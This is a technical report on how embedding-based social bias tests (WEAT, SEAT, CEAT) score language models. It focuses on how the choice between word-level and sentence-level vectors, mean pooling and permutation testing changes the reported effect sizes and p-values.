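# Word-level and sentence-level encodings in embedding-based bias tests, and whether sentence vectors hide social bias

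## Which vector a bias test measures

Embedding-based bias tests check a language model for social stereotypes by comparing vectors, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. A typical test measures whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers, and women's names closer to words about family. The design comes from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test introduced in 1998 in which people sort words as quickly as they can. If someone responds faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words than when insects are, that counts as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasantness. Embedding tests use closeness between vectors instead of response time.

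When researchers built the first embedding-based bias tests, each word had a single vector. Later language models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence where it occurs, and testers can also derive a vector for the whole sentence. Two testers who use the same names, sentences and formula may still report different scores, sometimes with opposite signs, because they took different vectors from the model.

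### Four vectors from one sentence

Suppose the input is "This is Katie." and the tester wants to know how a model represents the name.

A static word vector is the same in every sentence. GloVe, a method from 2014, derives one vector per word from counts of which words occur near which others. The GloVe collection used in the first bias tests has 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each, based on 840 billion tokens of web text. In that collection, "Will" has a single vector for both the man's name and the verb.

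The models that recur in this literature, ELMo and BERT (both 2018) and GPT-2 (2019), produce contextual vectors instead. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. ELMo's tokens are whole words and punctuation marks. BERT and GPT-2 have a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments (subwords), so a common name usually stays whole, while a rarer one may be split into several subwords. If "Katie" stays whole, the sentence has four tokens, counting the full stop. The network then computes a vector for each token, layer by layer, using other tokens in the sentence as context. BERT uses the tokens on both sides. ELMo gets a similar effect by combining a network that runs forwards through the sentence with one that runs backwards. GPT-2 uses only the tokens to the left. The contextual vector at "Katie" is a word-level encoding because it belongs to the name, even though the sentence has influenced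 it.

The other two candidates represent the whole sentence, so both count as sentence-level encodings. One is the average of all the token vectors (mean pooling), in which "Katie" contributes a quarter of the total and "This", "is" and the full stop contribute the rest. The other is the vector of a single summary token. BERT's tokenizer puts an extra token, CLS, at the start of every input, and researchers commonly use its vector to represent everything that follows. In GPT-type models, the summary token is the last one, because only its vector can depend on the whole input. In "This is Katie." the last token is the full stop.

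Whichever vector the tester picks, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out and only direction matters. (In many contextual models the vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions, a condition called anisotropy, so that even unrelated texts have high cosines.)

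### From cosines to a bias score

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of the paper that *Science* published in 2017, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The test uses two lists of target words, X and Y, to represent the groups being compared, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, to represent the qualities. In the career test, X contains eight men's names (including John and Paul), Y contains eight women's names (including Amy and Joan), A contains career words such as "salary" and "office", and B contains family words such as "wedding" and "cousins". Lists are safer than single words because any one word carries unrelated meanings.

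Each target word w gets an association score, its average cosine with the A words minus its average cosine with the B words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

A positive value means that w lies closer to the career words than to the family words. The test statistic adds these scores up over each target list and takes the difference:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over y in Y

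The effect size d, which is the number most papers report as "the bias", uses means instead of sums and divides by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

For example, suppose X contains John and Paul, with associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and Y contains Amy and Katie, with associations of −0.02 and 0.02. The means are 0.08 for X and 0.00 for Y, so the numerator of d is 0.08. The denominator is the population standard deviation of all four values. Their mean is 0.04, and they deviate from it by 0.06, 0.02, −0.06 and −0.02, so the average squared deviation is 0.002 and the standard deviation is about 0.0447. Dividing 0.08 by 0.0447 gives a d of about 1.79.

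That is close to the largest value possible. For two lists of equal size, the overall variance equals the variance within the lists plus the square of half the gap between their means. The standard deviation is therefore at least half the gap, and d is at most 2. It equals 2 only when all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share a different one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the same maximum in a footnote, but their code used the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of words, and later implementations have copied it. Calculated this way, d for the four-name example is 1.55 instead of 1.79, and the maximum for a test with sixteen names is about 1.94. The GloVe score on the career test, 1.81, is close to that maximum.

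The same four numbers show two more properties of d. First, d measures the difference between the groups but doesn't show which group causes it. Amy and Katie average exactly zero, so on average they lean towards neither career nor family, yet the score is very high. Second, d doesn't depend on scale. If another choice of vector made all four associations a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.79. A high score therefore means that the two lists separate cleanly, even if the distance between them is small.

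For statistical significance WEAT uses a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that the two target lists do not differ in their relative similarity to A and B. If that were true, it would make no difference which names carried the label X and which the label Y, so the tester reshuffles the labels in every possible way, always keeping the lists equal in size, and counts how often a reshuffled split beats the real one:

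p = Pr( s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B) )

Here Xᵢ and Yᵢ run over all the equal splits of the pooled target words. Four names allow only six splits. In the example, the real split has the largest test statistic, 0.16, and the other five give 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. The stricter version of the test, which uses "greater than or equal to", counts the real split itself, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. The effect size is near its maximum but is not significant, because four names are too few. Sixteen names allow 12,870 splits, so p can fall below one in ten thousand.

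These figures resemble the ones psychologists report, but the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing its p-values and effect sizes directly with those of the human test. A small p means that the split between these names is unlikely to be an accident of labelling. The test can provide evidence of bias, but it cannot show that a model has none, because a large p can also result from too few words, as above, from word lists that miss the stereotype, or from a vector that carries little information about the tested word.

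### From words to sentences and back

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended these tests from static vectors to language models. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) keeps every formula above but replaces each word with a set of short sentences containing it, and the word's vector with a vector for each whole sentence. Using sentences also let the researchers test concepts that a single word cannot express, since a group such as African Americans has no common one-word name.

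May and colleagues ran most of their tests with "semantically bleached" sentence templates, which are meant to add as little meaning as possible. They inserted each name into eight templates, including "This is Katie.", "Katie is here." and "The person's name is Katie." Attribute words went into similar templates, such as "This is freedom." and "They are quiet." The templates rely on pointing words such as "this" and "here" so that differences between sentence vectors should come from the inserted word and not from the contexts in which it appeared during training. Unbleached templates add meaning relevant to the bias. For example, "Amy is an engineer." comes from a test of whether success in a job that people associate with men changes how the model represents a woman. The bleached templates may not be as neutral as intended, a doubt May and colleagues raised themselves after seeing their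 mixed results.

Filling templates changes the statistics as well as the vectors. Eight names in eight frames make 64 sentences for each target list, so the permutation test has far more items to shuffle and can return much smaller p-values, although eight sentences about Katie are hardly independent evidence about women's names. When there are more than 100,000 possible splits, as there are here, the SEAT code draws 99,999 at random and adds one to the count of those that match or beat the real split, so p cannot fall below 0.00001. Templates also give words unequal weight. A countable noun such as "caress" yields fourteen sentences and an adjective such as "quiet" only three, so nouns dominate the mean of an attribute list that mixes the two.

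Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the sentence templates but returned to testing word vectors. They passed the same sentence through the model but took the contextual vector of the tested word, before any pooling. They argued that a sentence-level encoding mixes the association of interest with whatever else the sentence contributes, which can hide a bias. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, call the sentence-level version s-SEAT and the word-level version w-SEAT. The two differ only in the encoding level.

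Three of the eight name templates begin with the name ("Katie is here.", "Katie is there.", "Katie is a person."). GPT-2 computes a word's vector only from that word and the words before it, so the word-level vector for "Katie" is the same in all three, and the templates supply less variety of context than their number suggests. BERT also uses the words after the name, so its three vectors differ.

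The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from Guo and Caliskan's (2020) *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, uses sentences from Reddit instead of templates. A contextual model has no single vector for "Katie", so it has no single WEAT score. With five words in each of the four lists and only two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways to choose one vector for each word, and each choice has its own effect size, d. Guo and Caliskan therefore treat bias as a distribution. They collect sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. They then pick one sentence at random for each word, take the word-level encodings, compute an ordinary WEAT effect size, and repeat this process 10,000 times.

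To sum up the distribution they borrow a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines results from separate studies. The combined effect size is a weighted mean of the individual ones:

combined d = (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_N d_N) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N), with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance within draw i, which Guo and Caliskan set to the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of dᵢ. The term σ² is the variance between draws. It measures how much more the 10,000 effect sizes vary than expected from the Vᵢ, and is zero if they don't vary more than that. Draws with a small Vᵢ get more weight, but when σ² is large compared with the Vᵢ, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to a plain average. The standard error is the square root of 1 / (v₁ + … + v_N). The p-value is two-tailed because combined scores are sometimes negative, which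 means the association runs against the stereotype.

With 10,000 draws and effect sizes that have a standard deviation of 0.5, that standard error is only about 0.005. A combined d of 0.02, negligible by any ordinary standard, would then lie four standard errors from zero. The published results include similar cases. On one test of European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2) had a combined d of 0.01 with p below 0.01. In CEAT, the size of the combined d is therefore more informative than its significance, and the spread around it is also informative. Guo and Caliskan regard the template scores of Tan and Celis as single draws from such a distribution, and a single draw can be far from the centre.

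The table lists which vector each procedure uses. May and colleagues tested the original GPT rather than GPT-2, so the GPT-2 entries for SEAT follow Tan and Celis, who applied the same rule to the newer model.

| Procedure | What goes into the model | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, sentence level | Template sentence | Mean of all token vectors | CLS token | Last token |
| SEAT, rows labelled "word" | The tested word alone | Mean of all token vectors | CLS token | Last token |
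| SEAT, word level | Template sentence | Tested word | Tested word, first piece | Tested word, first piece |
| CEAT | Reddit sentence | Tested word | Tested word, last piece | Tested word, last piece |

All the procedures sum the vectors from ELMo's layers and use the top layer for BERT. The entries on split words follow the original papers; an appendix to Husse and Spitz reverses them, listing the first piece for CEAT and the last for the word-level SEAT. Which piece a test uses usually matters less than whether it uses a word or sentence vector.

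The ELMo column describes what the testers intended to measure. Husse and Spitz found that the original SEAT code passed each sentence to ELMo as a single string instead of a list of words, so ELMo returned vectors for single characters. Tan and Celis built on that code and repeated the mistake. The ELMo scores in both 2019 papers are therefore based on character vectors and are not reliable evidence about either encoding level.

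Testers choose the encoding level and the source of context separately, though this often isn't clear from the tests' names. Word-level SEAT and CEAT both measure the word's vector, but they take their sentences from different sources and combine the scores differently. Testers can also run CEAT on sentence-level encodings, as Husse and Spitz did. Published SEAT and CEAT scores for the same model may therefore differ for several reasons at once.

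### A word on its own is not a word-level encoding

May and colleagues report most of their tests twice, in rows labelled "word" and "sent". Both rows use the same level of encoding and differ only in the input. In the "word" rows the model receives a bare name, such as "Katie", as its entire input, and in the "sent" rows it receives a name in a template. The code extracts a vector by the same rule in both cases, which with BERT means the CLS vector. The second row of the table is commonly misread because the labels suggest a comparison between word-level and sentence-level encodings.

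The labels make sense because the paper treats WEAT as the special case of SEAT in which the sentence is one word long. This is exactly right for static vectors. The average of one GloVe vector is that vector, and the "word" rows for GloVe reproduce the original WEAT scores, including the 1.81 on the career test. The equivalence partly holds for GPT-2, because the last token of a one-word input is the last piece of that word, so the vector belongs to the word but is computed without any context. It fails for BERT, because CLS is a separate token from the word however short the input is.

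Tan and Celis report all three conditions side by side and label the contextual vector of the word inside its sentence "c-word". On the test that pairs science and arts words with male and female terms, the smaller BERT model has an effect size of −0.23 for the isolated word, 0.11 for the sentence-level encoding of the template and 1.02 for the word-level encoding in the same template. Someone who mistook the "word" row, which is the isolated word, for the word-level encoding would report a weak effect against the stereotype instead of a strong one in its favour. Only the comparison between the last two figures isolates encoding level, because both use the same sentences.

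Software can introduce the same mix-up. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, describe a Python package that collects fairness measures for language models. Their worked example of WEAT on BERT uses lists of single words ("math", "poetry", "brother") and takes the vector at position 0 of the output, which is where BERT's tokenizer puts CLS. A user who follows the example therefore runs a word test on sentence-level encodings of isolated words. Because the package leaves the extraction step to the user, a small code change is enough to read the word's own vector, but the user has to know that the change is needed.

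## What averaging over a sentence does to the bias score

Averaging a word's vector with the rest of its sentence does not by itself lower the effect size d, because d ignores scale. In the mean-pooled vector of "This is Katie." the name is one token out of four, but this does not cut d to a quarter. The effect size falls when the rest of the sentence varies from one tested item to the next. The derivation below is original to this report and uses only the WEAT formulas and ordinary algebra.

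Take a sentence of n tokens. Let w be the vector at the tested word and C the sum of the other n − 1 vectors, the context. The mean-pooled sentence vector is

m = (w + C) / n

A cosine is the dot product of two vectors after each has been scaled to length 1. The association score is therefore a dot product with one fixed vector g, the average of the unit-length A vectors minus the average of the unit-length B vectors:

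s(w, A, B) = (w · g) / |w|

In the career test, g points from family towards career. Putting m in place of w makes the n cancel:

s(m, A, B) = (w · g + C · g) / |w + C|

Now suppose that the tested words' vectors all have the same length L, and that the sums w + C all have the same length R. Then

s(m, A, B) = (L / R) × (s(w, A, B) + t), with t = (C · g) / L

The term t measures how far the context itself leans towards career or family, in the same units as the word's association. The factor L/R is the shrinkage.

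The amount of shrinkage depends on how similar the token vectors are. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that the average of n unit-length vectors has length √(1 − D(n − 1)/n), where D is the mean of (1 − cosine) over all pairs. They apply this to sentences in a longer text, but it holds for any unit vectors, including those of tokens. If four token vectors all point the same way, their average has length 1 and L/R is the naive figure of a quarter, which is one end of its range. If they are at right angles to each other, the average has length 0.5 and L/R is a half.

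### The same context for every word

With a single template, such as "This is ___.", every name has the same context, so t is the same for all of them. Every association is multiplied by L/R and shifted by the same amount. The shift cancels when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's, and L/R cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of d.

For example, the four names used earlier had associations of 0.10 (John), 0.06 (Paul), −0.02 (Amy) and 0.02 (Katie). With L/R at a quarter and t at 0.04, these become 0.035, 0.025, 0.005 and 0.015. The gap between the group means falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and the standard deviation from 0.0447 to 0.0112, so d is still 1.79. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, describe an extreme case of the same property, in which each target list has a single word and the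 effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying similarities.

The cancellation depends on dividing by the standard deviation, and some recent measures skip that step. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma before and after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). Its SEAT-style baseline averages the token vectors of each sentence and reports a plain difference between mean cosines. If fine-tuning changes L/R, such a score changes even when the stereotype has stayed the same. Jeliński and colleagues raise the general problem, and instead describe each sentence by its similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. On one benchmark with Llama, the anchor version identified the models that had become more biased with an accuracy of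 0.964, compared with 0.778 for the baseline, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Attribute words go into templates too. If the A and B words appear in the same templates, the effect of the templates cancels out in g, which only gets shorter. If the templates differ, g keeps some of that difference. SEAT has more templates for nouns than for adjectives, so if one list has more nouns than the other, g shifts towards the noun templates. The test then scores the names partly on how much their sentences resemble those templates.

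### A different context for every word

Natural sentences give each name its own surroundings, so t varies. Suppose that it varies independently of the names: the men's and women's sentences lean equally towards career on average, and a name's own association does not predict what its context will be. The expected gap between the group means then stays as it was, apart from the factor L/R, which cancels. The spread does not, because the variances of independent quantities add. With r as the ratio of the variance of t to the original variance of s,

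d for the sentence vectors = d for the word vectors / √(1 + r)

Suppose the contexts of John and Amy each add 0.0775 towards career and those of Paul and Katie each subtract 0.0775. The variance of t is then about 0.006, three times the example's original variance of 0.002, so r is 3. Before shrinkage, the four scores become 0.1775 for John, −0.0175 for Paul, 0.0575 for Amy and −0.0575 for Katie. The group means are still 0.08 and 0.00, but the standard deviation has doubled to about 0.0895, so d falls from 1.79 to about 0.89.

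Amy's sentence now scores above Paul's, so in this case the groups have become harder to tell apart. A lower effect size d does not always mean that. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, a 2024 analysis of WEAT and similar scores, shows that d can change with the variance of the associations while the groups remain as separable as before.

Longer sentences make r larger. If every context token adds the same independent variance v, then r is (n − 1)v divided by the original variance. When v equals the original variance, meaning that a context token varies as much along the career axis as the names do, d is divided by √n. The example's d of 1.79 falls to 0.89 in four-token sentences, 0.60 in nine-token sentences and 0.45 in sixteen-token sentences. Nine tokens is a realistic length for this literature because, as Husse and Spitz note, CEAT keeps four words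 on either side of the tested word.

The formula gives the average result over many draws of contexts, but a single draw can be far from it. With eight names in each list and r at 3, chance differences between the two groups' contexts move d by about 0.4 in either direction. A tester who picks one natural sentence per name and reports one effect size may find 0.5 or 1.3 when the average is 0.89.

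ELMo's sentence vectors are averages, and Husse and Spitz's measurements on the career test fit the prediction. Moving from word to sentence vectors barely changes the bias score in templates but cuts it by almost two thirds in Reddit comments.

Gao and colleagues similarly separated length from content in a text retrieval experiment. They lengthened each sentence in a corpus by joining it to copies of itself, to the sentences that followed it, or to random sentences from the same corpus. On research abstracts, going from one sentence to ten drew the text vectors together about three times as much with random sentences as with copies. That crowding alone would not lower d. The change in each text's nearest neighbour is a closer parallel. A search still found the same neighbour almost every time after copying, but only about 70% of the time after joining two different sentences, and less often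 with longer texts. Like a fixed template, repetition adds length without adding anything that differs between items.

### Where the assumptions fail

Equal lengths are the easiest assumption to break. Cosine similarity divides by |w + C|, which is larger when a sentence's tokens point in similar directions, so L/R differs even between sentences with the same number of tokens. It varies more when the number of tokens also differs: L/R is between a quarter and a half for a four-token sentence, and between a ninth and a third for a nine-token sentence. If men's names occurred in longer sentences, sentence length alone would make their associations look weaker, regardless of any link to careers. Token vectors also differ in length, and one three times as long as its neighbours counts three times as much in the average.

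The context words in a sentence may also correlate with each other, because they usually share a topic. A sentence that contains "salary" is more likely than most to contain "office". If the leans of any two context tokens have a correlation of ρ, the variance of t is (n − 1)v(1 + (n − 2)ρ) instead of (n − 1)v. With nine tokens and a modest ρ of 0.2, the example's d drops to about 0.40 instead of 0.60. Function words such as "the" probably have the opposite effect, since they vary less along the career axis than names do.

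A correlation between contexts and groups is more serious because it changes the numerator. Suppose John and Paul each occur in sentences that lean towards career by 0.05, while Amy and Katie each occur in sentences that lean towards family by the same amount. Averaging then widens the gap between the groups from 0.08 to 0.18 and raises d from 1.79 to 1.95. Part of this higher bias score reflects the sentences in which the names appear in the chosen corpus, which the tester may or may not want to measure.

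The derivation also treats w and C as separate, but in a contextual model they are not. Attention, which passes information between tokens in models such as BERT and GPT-2, mixes some of the context into the vector at "Katie" and, in BERT, some of "Katie" into the vectors around it. The word-level score therefore includes some context variance before any pooling, and the pooled vector contains the name more than once. If each of three context tokens carries a fifth of the name's own lean, the name's total contribution rises by a factor of 1.6. The effective r then drops from 3 to 3/1.6², or about 1.2, and d falls only to 1.21.

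Averaging token vectors can greatly blur the differences between texts. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures this blurring with a score between 0 and 1, which is high when two texts have nearly the same average vector but their token vectors are spread out differently. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT had a mean score of 0.396. Two encoders built from BERT by contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a model to place related texts together and unrelated ones apart, scored 0.018 and 0.029. However, a fine-tuned version of MiniLM scored 0.313, higher than the original model's 0.242. Hara and colleagues attribute the low scores to token vectors that cluster around a common centre within each text.

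In an encoder like that, the vector at "Katie" is almost the same as the sentence average, so word-level and sentence-level encodings should give similar bias scores. Similar scores would be weak evidence that the name's association had survived, because the word's vector would also reflect much of the context. Hara and colleagues tested a different property, whether averages distinguish whole texts.

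### Summary tokens are not averages

Training determines how BERT's CLS vector and the last-token vector of a GPT-type model are computed, and the arithmetic above does not constrain them. In each attention layer, the summary token receives a weighted sum of transformed token vectors. The weights depend on the input, the transformation is a learned matrix, and further non-linear steps follow. Mean pooling weights every token vector by 1/n without transforming it.

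Changing the weights alone would invalidate the prediction. In the four-token example with r at 3, if the name has a weight of 0.7 and the other three tokens share the rest equally, the effective r is about 0.06 and d is 1.74, almost its word-level value. If the name has a weight of 0.05, d is 0.16. A summary token can therefore preserve a name's association much better than an average does, or it can lose nearly all of it. Only measurement can show which happens in a given model.

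In *LMK > CLS Landmark Pooling for Dense Embeddings*, Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off between CLS pooling and averaging. CLS works as a learned selector, whereas averaging weakens a strong local signal by spreading weight over tokens that carry little information. They also found that CLS favours the start of a text. Many current encoders use rotary position encodings, with which attention between tokens tends to weaken with distance, and CLS sits at position 0. When the multilingual encoder mmBERT processed documents of more than 8,192 tokens, attention from CLS was concentrated on the early tokens. Fine-tuning on longer texts reduced this effect but did not remove it.

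Two things limit how far that finding applies to "Katie is here." and "The person's name is Katie." The original BERT encodes absolute positions, so the argument about rotary encodings does not cover it. Doshi and colleagues also observed the decay over thousands of tokens, and it has little room to appear in sentences of six or seven.

The early preference also depends on training. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight models for document search, using questions whose answers lay at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of Wikipedia articles. Every model came to favour the position it had seen in training. Qwen3-0.6B, which uses the last token as its summary, scored 0.672 on answers near the start of a passage after training on early answers, and 0.415 after training on late ones (1 is a perfect ranking).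 On answers far into the passage, it scored 0.407 after early training and 0.702 after late training. One encoder, ModernBERT-base, depended on the training data in the same way whether its summary was CLS, the last token, the mean or the maximum. Before this fine-tuning, the encoders mildly favoured early text and the GPT-type models mildly favoured late text. The bias tests of 2019 and 2020 used models without such fine-tuning, so the place of the name in a template may have affected their sentence-level scores slightly.

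Dilution can also affect summary tokens. Gao and colleagues encoded groups of ten sentences as single texts with bge-large, an embedding model that uses the vector of the CLS token to represent the text. The more the sentences in a group differed from one another, the further the text's vector was from the vectors of the individual sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The direction of the effect matches the theory of averages, but its strength depends on what the model has learned.

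### Why a weaker effect can have a smaller p-value

May and colleagues found that their sentence tests tended to produce more significant associations than their word tests, but smaller effect sizes. This is because SEAT's permutation test treats the eight sentences about each name as separate items.

Tested as single words, the four names give a p of 1/6. If each name is put into eight templates that don't change its score, John's 0.10 appears eight times, Paul's 0.06 eight times, and so on. The effect size is still 1.79, but 32 items allow 601,080,390 equal splits, and only the real one reaches the observed difference. SEAT's code would report its minimum p of 0.00001, even though the templates added no information about men's or women's names.

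The general rule takes two steps. When a tester splits N items at random into two equal lists, the real difference between the lists lies roughly

z = d√N / 2

standard deviations from zero, with d calculated from the sample standard deviation, as the published code does. Placing each word in k templates multiplies N by k, while variation between the templates divides d by √(1 + r). The new z is therefore the old one times √(k/(1 + r)), and it rises whenever r is less than k − 1. With eight templates, any r below 7 gives a smaller effect and a smaller p-value together. At r = 3, d halves and z still goes up by about 40%.

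The simplest encoder that May and colleagues tested averages the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words. These vectors are static, meaning that a word's vector does not depend on the words around it, so this encoder comes closest to meeting the conditions of the derivation. The effect sizes in the table come from their results. The values of r and z follow from the formulas above, assuming that variation between templates accounts for the whole drop in d.

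| Test | Names per list | d, name alone | d, name in templates | Implied r | z, name alone | z, name in templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 8 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| Men's and women's names, competence | 8 | 1.62 | 0.79 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| European American and African American names, pleasantness | 32 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

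On the first two tests, the results for isolated names are no longer significant at 0.01 once May and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran. The sentence versions remain significant after the correction, although the competence effect is half as large as it is for isolated names. On the third test, using sentences reduces d by almost two thirds but raises z slightly.

The table also shows that using the same templates for every name does not fully create the fixed-context case. Within a template, the context is constant and cancels, but SEAT pools sentences from all eight templates, so differences between "This is Katie." and "The person's name is Katie." end up in the denominator of d. How much this affects d depends on whether the templates differ along the axis that the attribute words define, which may be why the career score barely changes and the pleasantness score drops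 sharply.

A tester can avoid both problems by averaging each name's eight association scores before calculating d. Every name appears in the same templates, so differences between templates largely cancel, and the permutation test goes back to shuffling names. Shuffling all of a name's sentences together as a block corrects the p-value but doesn't change d. CEAT uses one sentence per word in each draw, so it has no double counting to correct.

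## The first sentence-level test and its mixed results

In 2019, May and colleagues tested seven encoders, the simplest of which averaged GloVe vectors. The language models ELMo, GPT and BERT scored much lower than most of the others on race and gender, and some of their results contradicted one another. May and colleagues suspected that the test did not work as intended on such models. In 2022, Husse and Spitz found that a coding error had caused part of the problem.

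### How each encoder made its sentence vector

InferSent and GenSen use recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state at each step. InferSent's developers trained it to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 4,096 numbers in its sentence vector is the largest value at that position across all the word states (max pooling). GenSen was trained on several tasks, including translation and parsing, and uses the state after the last word as its sentence vector. The Universal Sentence Encoder averages vectors for words and word pairs, then passes the result through further network layers.

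May and colleagues intended ELMo's sentence vector to be an average, and used a summary token for GPT and the large version of BERT. The calculation of how averaging dilutes a single word's contribution therefore applies directly to GloVe and ELMo, but doesn't settle whether dilution occurs in the other five encoders.

### The tests

May and colleagues reused all ten WEAT tests. Two check the method on associations that almost everyone shares: flowers are more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons. Three pair European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Another three concern gender (career and family, maths and arts, science and arts), and the last two cover illness and age. The researchers ran each test on isolated words and again on bleached templates. For five tests, they also wrote a version that replaces names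 with group terms such as "woman", or group terms with names. Significant associations were more common in the versions with names.

They added a test of the "angry black woman" stereotype, which portrays Black women as loud, angry and imposing. The target lists are fifteen names associated with white women, such as Molly and Claire, and fifteen associated with Black women, such as Keisha and Imani. One attribute list has eighteen adjectives, including "shrill", "hostile" and "domineering", mostly from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's discussion of the stereotype. The other has eighteen opposites, such as "quiet", "kind" and "submissive", which the first author compiled with an online thesaurus. A positive score means that the white women's names are closer to the gentle words and the Black women's names are closer to the angry ones.

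The intersectional stereotype concerns Black women in particular and contradicts common stereotypes of women in general. The test can't fully isolate this stereotype, because both target lists contain only women's names. An encoder that places all African American names near unpleasant words would probably score high too, since "abusive" is unpleasant and "friendly" is pleasant. Adding Black men's names would help to distinguish that broader racial bias from the stereotype about Black women.

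May and colleagues also wrote tests of a double bind that women face at work. In some of these tests, the sentences themselves have relevant meaning.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

May and colleagues list 46 tests to run on GPT in *sent bias*, the study's code repository. If they ran the same tests on all seven encoders, they got 322 results, and the full set also includes variants such as smaller BERT models. At a significance threshold of 0.01, about three of 322 tests would be significant by chance even if no encoder had any of the associations.

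To guard against this, May and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts all n p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no greater than 0.01/n, the next no greater than 0.01/(n − 1), and so on. The first result whose p-value exceeds its threshold counts as non-significant, and so does every result after it. With 322 results, the first threshold is about 0.00003.

The correction for multiple testing makes it hard for tests with short word lists to reach significance. With eight men's and eight women's names, even a perfect separation gives a p-value of about 0.00008, which passes only if no more than 128 results remain to be checked. On the career test with isolated names, three encoders had effect sizes between 1.78 and 1.84, close to the maximum, but none of these results was significant after the correction. Templates remove this obstacle by multiplying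 the number of items.

The table gives the effect size for isolated words first and for bleached sentences second. An asterisk marks a result that stays significant at 0.01 after the correction.

| Encoder | Flowers and insects, pleasantness | Race, pleasantness | Gender, career | "Angry black woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 1.50* / 1.56* | 1.41* / 0.52* | 1.81 / 1.74* | 1.10 / 0.62* |
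| InferSent | 1.56* / 1.65* | 1.33* / 1.07* | 1.78 / 1.69* | 1.18 / 0.98* |
| GenSen | 1.24* / 1.22* | 1.32* / 0.97* | 1.84 / 1.63* | 1.57* / 1.05* |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38* / 1.38* | 0.52 / 0.32 | 0.02 / 0.83* | −0.39 / −0.19 |
| ELMo (faulty code) | −0.03 / 0.42* | −0.40 / −0.38 | −0.45 / −0.38 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| GPT | 0.20 / 0.81* | 0.60 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.08 / −0.07 |
| BERT (large) | 0.22 / 0.62* | −0.11 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.08 | −0.32 / −0.17 |

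With sentence vectors, GloVe, InferSent and GenSen have significant scores on all four tests, while ELMo, GPT and BERT have them only on the flowers and insects test. Because GloVe, InferSent and GenSen score high on both the race test and the "angry black woman" test, these results don't show whether the "angry black woman" test detects anything the race test doesn't.

### Fewer associations, but not less bias

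The newer encoders appeared less biased, but May and colleagues did not conclude that they were, because SEAT, like WEAT, can detect a bias but can't show that there is none. The developers of these models had trained them on ordinary text without explicitly controlling for bias, so there was no obvious reason for the stereotypes to have disappeared. May and colleagues also warned against using the number of significant associations, or their average size, as an absolute measure of bias.

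The flowers and insects test supports their caution. BERT scores 0.62 in sentences and a non-significant 0.22 for isolated words, while GloVe scores about 1.5 in both conditions. BERT has presumably learned that people prefer flowers to insects, so its low scores suggest that the test detects even common associations weakly in BERT and could easily miss a social one.

### P-values that should have agreed

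May and colleagues had a more specific reason for doubt, which was that two similar tests gave different results for the same encoder. Test 7 of WEAT pairs maths and arts words with male and female terms, and Test 8 does the same with science and arts. The word lists are the same size, and both tests contrast the sciences with the arts, so an encoder with one association should have the other. Averaged GloVe vectors have both, with p = 0.00001 on each test when the inputs are sentences. For BERT, p is 0.00001 on maths and 0.14 on science. GenSen has the opposite pattern, with 0.12 on maths and 0.001 on science, and GPT's values are 0.89 and 0.0001. A weak maths list can't explain these differences, because BERT's significant result is on maths. The permutation test is one-sided, so GPT's 0.89 means that its maths association leaned slightly against the stereotype, while its science association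 strongly matched it.

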